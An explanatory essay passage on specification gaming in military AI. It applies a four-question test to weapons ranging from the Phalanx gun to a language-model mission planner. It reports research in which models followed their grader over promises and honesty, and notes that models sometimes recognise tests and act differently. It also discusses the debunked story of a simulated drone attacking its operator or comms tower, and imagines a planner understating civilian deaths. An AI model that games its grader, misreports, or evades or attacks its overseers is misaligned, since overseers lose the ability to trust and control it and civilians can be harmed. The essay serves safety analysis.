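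Without (d), an interceptor drone that has learned never to fire would seem as worrying as one that drops debris on unmapped houses. Both exploit their formula, but anyone who watches one trial will notice that the first one lets every intruder through.

A check is independent only if it uses information that the gamed score does not. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. A second person watching through the same camera would have made the same mistake.

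The answers for the six cases are:

| System | (a) Selected by score? | (b) Enough freedom? | (c) Cases occur in use? | (d) Escapes independent checks? | Gaming concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-defence gun, fixed rules | No | Not applicable | Yes | Sometimes | None |
| Automatically tuned guidance law | Yes | Very little | Yes | Unlikely | Minor |
| Trained classifier, fixed firing rules | Only the classifier, on its labels | Some | Yes | Unlikely | Minor |
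| Air-combat controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Serious |
| Language-model mission planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely if reviewers rely on its reports | Most serious |
| Imagined drone of 2023 | Yes | Yes | Depends on its design | No | Real, but easy to catch |

### A point-defence gun with fixed rules

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator choosing each target. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) lists it among the autonomous weapons that militaries have used for decades. The gun follows rules that engineers wrote, such as checking whether an object is heading for the ship at missile speed.

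Such a gun can still fail badly. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Short lists of rules tend to omit cases like this, in which a friendly ship is behind a decoy.

But no training process had favoured firing at chaff, so the answer to (a) is no. The gun's engineers should look for omitted cases and for tricks an enemy might use.

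### A guidance law with tuned parameters

A guidance law is a rule that turns a target's measured movement into steering commands. The most common one, proportional navigation, fits on a line:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

The line of sight runs from the interceptor to its target. Suppose the interceptor closes at 80 metres per second and the line turns at 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second. With N = 3 the interceptor accelerates sideways at 12 metres per second squared, and with N = 5 at 20. A tuning program simulates thousands of interceptions with different values of N and keeps the value with the smallest average miss.

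The answer to (a) is yes, but the program can only change how hard the drone steers. The guidance law doesn't receive the map, so no value of N can make the drone steer toward the blank parts of it. The program might set N too high because the simulated sensor is unrealistically precise. A high N amplifies sensor noise, so a real interceptor would visibly steer jerkily from its first flights.

Engineers can also check every option. N has only 41 values between 2 and 6 in steps of 0.1, and their results fit on one graph. Ten parameters with 41 settings each have about 13 million billion combinations, too many for anyone to check. If some of those parameters also control where the drone meets the intruder, tuning the law begins to offer the same opportunities for specification gaming as training a controller.

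### An image classifier that feeds fixed rules

Suppose the interceptor gets its confidence, c, from a neural network trained on 100,000 labelled photographs of drones, and hand-written rules then determine whether it fires. Training rewards the network only for matching the labels, never for a shot, so it can't teach the network to favour shots fired over unmapped houses.

The network may still learn the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models, mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital that had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The interceptor's classifier could make a similar mistake if most of the photographs of hostile drones came from one test range with a pale concrete floor. It would do well on other photographs from that range but badly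 at the base.

The labels were correct, but the photographs were badly chosen. One could still call this gaming, since the network scores well in a way that defeats the purpose. However, an ordinary independent check, using a few hundred pictures from somewhere else, would probably reveal the problem.

### An air-combat controller trained by reinforcement learning

Controllers trained in simulated air combat meet the first three conditions. A reward function shapes them over millions or billions of steps, they choose their own manoeuvres and sometimes their own shots, and their rewards omit things that matter in war, such as people on the ground.

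The answer to (d) depends on the omission. An experienced pilot watching a recording will spot a reckless head-on attack at once. A danger to airliners is harder to spot. Suppose a controller survives more often if it fires from very long range and turns away early. Training will favour such shots, and some of the missiles that miss will fly on into civilian traffic. If the simulator contains no airliners, the reward can't reflect the danger. A flight trial won't reveal it either, because the military keeps civilian aircraft out of the area. A reviewer would have to think of airliners without a prompt from the test results.

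Airliners do fly near fighting. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

Gaming is therefore a serious concern for these controllers, and their developers should plan independent checks before training begins. The immediate danger is smaller because no such controller is publicly known to release live weapons, and a pilot who knows about the civilian traffic can refuse the shot.

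### A language-model agent that plans missions

A planning agent built on a language model might read intelligence reports, assign drones to targets, choose their routes and write a summary for the officer who approves the plan. A military could train the agent on its scores in simulated missions. Even if the military doesn't, the underlying model's developer has usually trained the model by reinforcement learning on many other tasks.

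That training has side effects. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems. A planner also has plenty of freedom, since it can put almost anything into a plan or a report.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a study that looked for a more general tendency, called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader (whatever process scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can learn one particular cheat, such as skipping difficult tests in a program, without representing a grader.

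Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader, and the size of the difference between the copies shows how strongly.

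They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one. Its preferences among other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

They then set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for the job. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

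| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The method also identified two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one comparison, the shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the first model, but only from 2 to 15 for the second.

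Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks were short programming problems, that the trend comes from a single training run, and that they had to revise the documents and the training method extensively to get reliable results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, although the replication may also have failed because the documents didn't suit the new model.

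Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why a trait becomes more common during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures behind such changes. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them.

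Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many environments. More varied training would probably add to this advantage. Splitting a million practice runs evenly over 10 kinds of task gives a model 100,000 runs to learn a trick specific to each kind, while splitting them over 1,000 kinds gives it only 1,000 runs for each. The habit of working out what the grader checks can help in all million runs in both cases.

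This makes the findings more relevant to a mission planner than to a dogfight controller. The controller learns one kind of task from a table of aircraft positions that doesn't describe a grader. It may well exploit its reward, but it is unlikely to become reward-seeking in this sense. A planner built on a general model can inherit the tendency from that model's training, even if the military never scores it. However, the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the models that companies normally release, and breaking a promise in a coding exercise is quite different from falsifying a military plan.

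The findings matter most for (d). Suppose officers reject any plan with more than five expected civilian deaths, and the planner supplies the estimate. A reward-seeking planner could get more plans approved by writing lower estimates, and an officer who read only its summary could not tell. Højmark and colleagues also show transcripts in which models recognise an experiment as a test and choose the answer they expect the evaluators to approve. A planner might therefore behave well in an exercise and differently in an operation. The military would need a separate team to estimate civilian harm from its own data, without using the planner's text.

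### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's report, which Willison (2023) quotes, describes a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. Its training had favoured destroying the sites, and it attacked the operator whose refusals stopped it from doing so. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the next part of the account, in which the drone learned that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

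The Guardian picked up the story on 1 June, and news outlets around the world followed. On 2 June, according to PolitiFact, the Society corrected its report to say that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, and Hamilton agreed, so the story is not evidence about any real drone. Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the simulation to see that the outcome was plausible.

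It can still serve as a case for the test. The imagined drone earns points for destroying sites, so the answer to (a) is yes. It also has the freedom that (b) requires, since it can attack people and buildings on its own side. Whether such an attack pays depends on a detail of the design. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses four of the attacks:

obey the operator: 6 × 10 = 60 points

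kill the operator, if silence counts as permission: 10 × 10 = 100 points

kill the operator, if every attack needs an explicit yes: 0 points

If silence counts as permission, a penalty of more than 40 points makes killing the operator worse than obeying. But the drone can still get 100 points by destroying the tower, because the penalty doesn't cover that. If every attack needs explicit approval, neither killing the operator nor destroying the tower earns the drone any points, so no penalty is needed.

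So the answer to (c) is yes only for a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact. Some designers might choose that behavior, because otherwise an enemy could stop the drone by jamming its radio.

The answer to (d) is no. A simulated attack on the drone's own operator would be obvious in any replay. It would be harder to catch a drone that learned to prefer routes where hills block the radio signal, so that refusals arrive too late, because testers might blame poor reception.

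Wood replied to critics that a real simulation of this kind would have been a reason to fix the drone, not to abandon the project. Militaries test weapons to find dangerous behaviour, and a drone that fired on its operator would not pass the Pentagon's review. Wood also pointed out that critics had used the story to demand human control, although a human in the story could already stop each attack.

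Wood worried more that developers would learn to hide failed tests to avoid public outrage. In February 2007 the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed as they crossed the international date line over the Pacific. The aircraft got home, and engineers soon corrected the software. A manufacturer that feared bad publicity could instead have kept its aircraft away from the date line and said nothing.

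This argument is convincing for failures that testers can recognise, but less so for the drone that seeks out poor reception, because testers won't fix the drone if they all read its test result as a pass.

### Objections to the test

The answer to (a) is a matter of degree. Engineers who have rerun the same 30 scenarios for ten years have to some extent selected a gun's behaviour by its score, and a contractor who picks the best of 20 builds has done so more strongly. The test separates a fixed gun from a controller trained over billions of steps, but it is less useful for systems in between. For those, engineers can compare successive versions, as they would for a suspected simulator error.

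Mixed systems are easy to misjudge. Suppose the team with the image classifier retrains it to increase the interceptor's overall robustness and leaves the firing rules alone. A shot with c = 0.92 and d = 80 has margins of 0.2 and 0.6, so its robustness is 0.2. If the classifier outputs 1.0 for every drone, the same shot has a robustness of 0.6. Training can therefore triple the score without making the network any better at identifying drones, and the interceptor will fire at friendly ones. An engineer who examined only the firing rules would wrongly answer no to (a), because those rules aren't trained. The team has to ask the four questions about every component whose training depends on the formula.

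The test may also direct attention to the less important problem. No gaming was involved when the Phalanx hit the Missouri or when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Suppose an omission harms people in 20 of 1,000 engagements without gaming, and gaming would add 40 more. If the chance of gaming is 10 percent, it adds 4 harmful engagements on average, and the ordinary omission deserves most of the effort. Gaming adds as much expected harm as the omission when its chance reaches 50 percent. A chance that high is implausible for a gun with fixed rules, but it may be realistic for a learned controller with a badly flawed reward, since Pan and colleagues saw hacking in more than half of their settings.

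An ordinary omission can also be harder to find than a gamed one, because gaming makes the failure more frequent. If gaming raises the harm rate from 2 to 6 percent, the chance that 50 trial engagements harm nobody falls from 36 to about 5 percent. The higher rate makes the failure easier to find only if the trials take place over ground like that around the base and somebody checks where the debris lands. Surveying that ground is worthwhile whether or not anyone trained the interceptor on its formula.
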